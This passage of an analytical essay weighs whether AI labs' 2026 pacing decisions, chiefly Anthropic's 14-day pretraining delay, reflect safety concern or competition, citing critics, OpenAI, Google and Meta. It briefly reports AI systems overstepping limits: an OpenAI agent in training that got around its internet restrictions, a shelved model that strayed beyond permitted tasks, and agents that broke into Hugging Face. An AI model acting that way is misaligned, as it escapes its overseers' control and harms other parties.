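Lifland welcomed the 14-day wait, partly because it lets Anthropic practice a technique that may matter more later, but he wants a longer one. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, because it discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thinks rules that only labs with many lawyers can comply with would let the leading companies shut everyone else out. This is a reasonable worry about any licensing system, but the proposed waiting period would apply only to labs at or near the frontier.

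The sharpest criticism was about whether outsiders can check what Anthropic does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Amodei partly agrees, and warns in his own essay against relying only on big technology companies to police themselves. He calls for a law but names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

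Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed in October, before listing on the Nasdaq on November 19, Anthropic had already told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay some work.

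It is less clear that the delay has hurt the company so far. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, so customers had new models to buy. The shares rose 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has stopped more work than Anthropic, though mostly after something went wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company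 then halted other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had released a successor by November 26, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned.

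These pauses weren't purely voluntary, because a company whose agents have just broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop and look for the fault. But OpenAI didn't argue that patients couldn't wait, the obvious defense for a lab that thought speed saved lives.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman write that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They treat this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. They propose that labs show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on this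 measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

Altman worried that AI was moving too fast, which he said was not a natural position for him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." Landymore joked about this, implying that Altman, as the head of one of the biggest AI labs, could do something about it.

Altman could act, and OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". But the company also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If OpenAI stopped and the others didn't, somebody else would build AI only a little later. This gives OpenAI a good reason to want common rules.

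Google hasn't visibly slowed down. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". In the racing model, when a rival speeds up, a profit-seeking lab does too, while a lab that cares enough about users slows down. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some work that autumn but also released new models in the same weeks as Google, so they did both. A few weeks is also too short to test this prediction, because labs plan models many months ahead.

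According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that the industry-wide slowdown others had called for wasn't necessary. He mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, and seems to have meant that companies can be careful without a common rule. He is not reported to have argued, as Andreessen would have, that a slowdown kills people.

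Many people who work at the labs want a slower pace too. Amodei linked to the website of an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and seems to have taken that phrase from it. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, more than 1,300 AI company employees signed the letter. That count needs confirming, but if it is roughly right, their view is useful evidence, because they know the technology well and many probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

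### Do the benefits set the pace?

The best evidence that the labs behave as the argument predicts is that Amodei left biology for AI in 2014, hoping to speed up medicine. He still cites AI's benefits as one of his reasons against halting its development, so his belief in them is probably more than rhetoric.

But the benefits do much more to explain why he wants to build AI than how fast he wants to build it. He chose 14 days for Anthropic and suggested 60 to 90 for everyone. He didn't compare the lives that might be lost through either period with the risk it might remove, though someone who thought mainly about patients would surely want that comparison.

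Amodei's case against a halt also mixes the benefits with his fear of authoritarian states and his belief that people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question is a good one because it sets aside the fear of authoritarian states. If Amodei would accept such a pause, that fear was his main reason for opposing a halt. If he would still refuse, either the benefits matter a great deal to him or he thinks the danger is small enough to manage without a pause. Mowshowitz suspects he would refuse.

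Competition explains more of what the labs have done. Anthropic's February policy made a pause depend on its lead. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge to slow down that applied only if every rival did the same. OpenAI wants common standards because it can't see what other labs are doing. On this view, the leading labs would move this fast anyway to keep up with each other, and the prospect of cures makes it easier for them to feel good about it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, reads Anthropic's behavior as a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and only then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month, which would leave very little time for the research.

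But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic postponed its next model while Google was releasing new ones, or why Amodei asked for a law that would slow his own company. The evidence of danger grew stronger during 2026. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on its work inside Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Mowshowitz says in *AI #194* that many people made large changes to their forecasts as a result. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6–12 months".

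So the best explanation is probably that new evidence of danger has persuaded Amodei and Altman that slower would be better, while competition limits how much either will slow down alone. Their belief in the benefits shows mainly in their refusal to stop altogether. But Altman puts keeping control ahead of the benefits, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

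### Is this motivated reasoning?

Critics on opposite sides have accused Anthropic of insincerity or hypocrisy. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought this accusation was convenient for people who want to accelerate. Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira also believes Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. He still calls the company hypocritical, because a lab known for its concern about safety makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

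Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause in AI development have changed since 2023. He now says the extra time would be very useful, since current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so his original objection no longer applies. He still opposes a pause, for reasons that also leave Anthropic at the frontier. People are right to suspect motivated reasoning when someone keeps a convenient conclusion after the original reason for it has gone. That reasoning can still be sincere, because a person who wants to keep building AI may find every argument for building it convincing.

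The best reply is that he changed his mind about speed after seeing the kind of evidence he had said would matter, even though the change was bad for business. His other reasons, such as the claim that China would overtake America if America stopped, may also be correct, whether or not they suit Anthropic.

Amodei's list of nine costly decisions is weaker evidence for his case because he chose the items himself. It also leaves out decisions that went the other way, such as dropping the pledge to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does things he greatly appreciates, even at substantial cost, and sometimes does other things that are "deeply disappointing".

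One disappointment is Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Politico reported on in October, a month after Amodei had called for a slower pace. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the danger was imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft needn't include everything a company wants, but thinks it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as late as September.

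Cimino's explanation is plausible for September. In November, Amodei proposed that a government should be able to block dangerous models, said that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and asked for the speed limit. The leaked draft will look like an early version if Anthropic now lobbies for those things in private, and like the company's real position if its lobbyists keep asking for less than Amodei does in public.

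Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings often appear close to product launches and financing events. This is weak evidence, because almost anything published by a company that releases a new model every few weeks will appear close to a launch, and Tech Trenches admits it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

A bigger problem with Amodei's promise to stop is that, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answered an earlier charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can verify some of his claims now, while others depend on the future. People can't verify a promise to stop now unless Anthropic publishes, in advance, what would make it stop. Anthropic has also said it will wait beyond the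 January pretraining date if it isn't satisfied with its progress, but outsiders can't judge that decision without knowing what would satisfy it.
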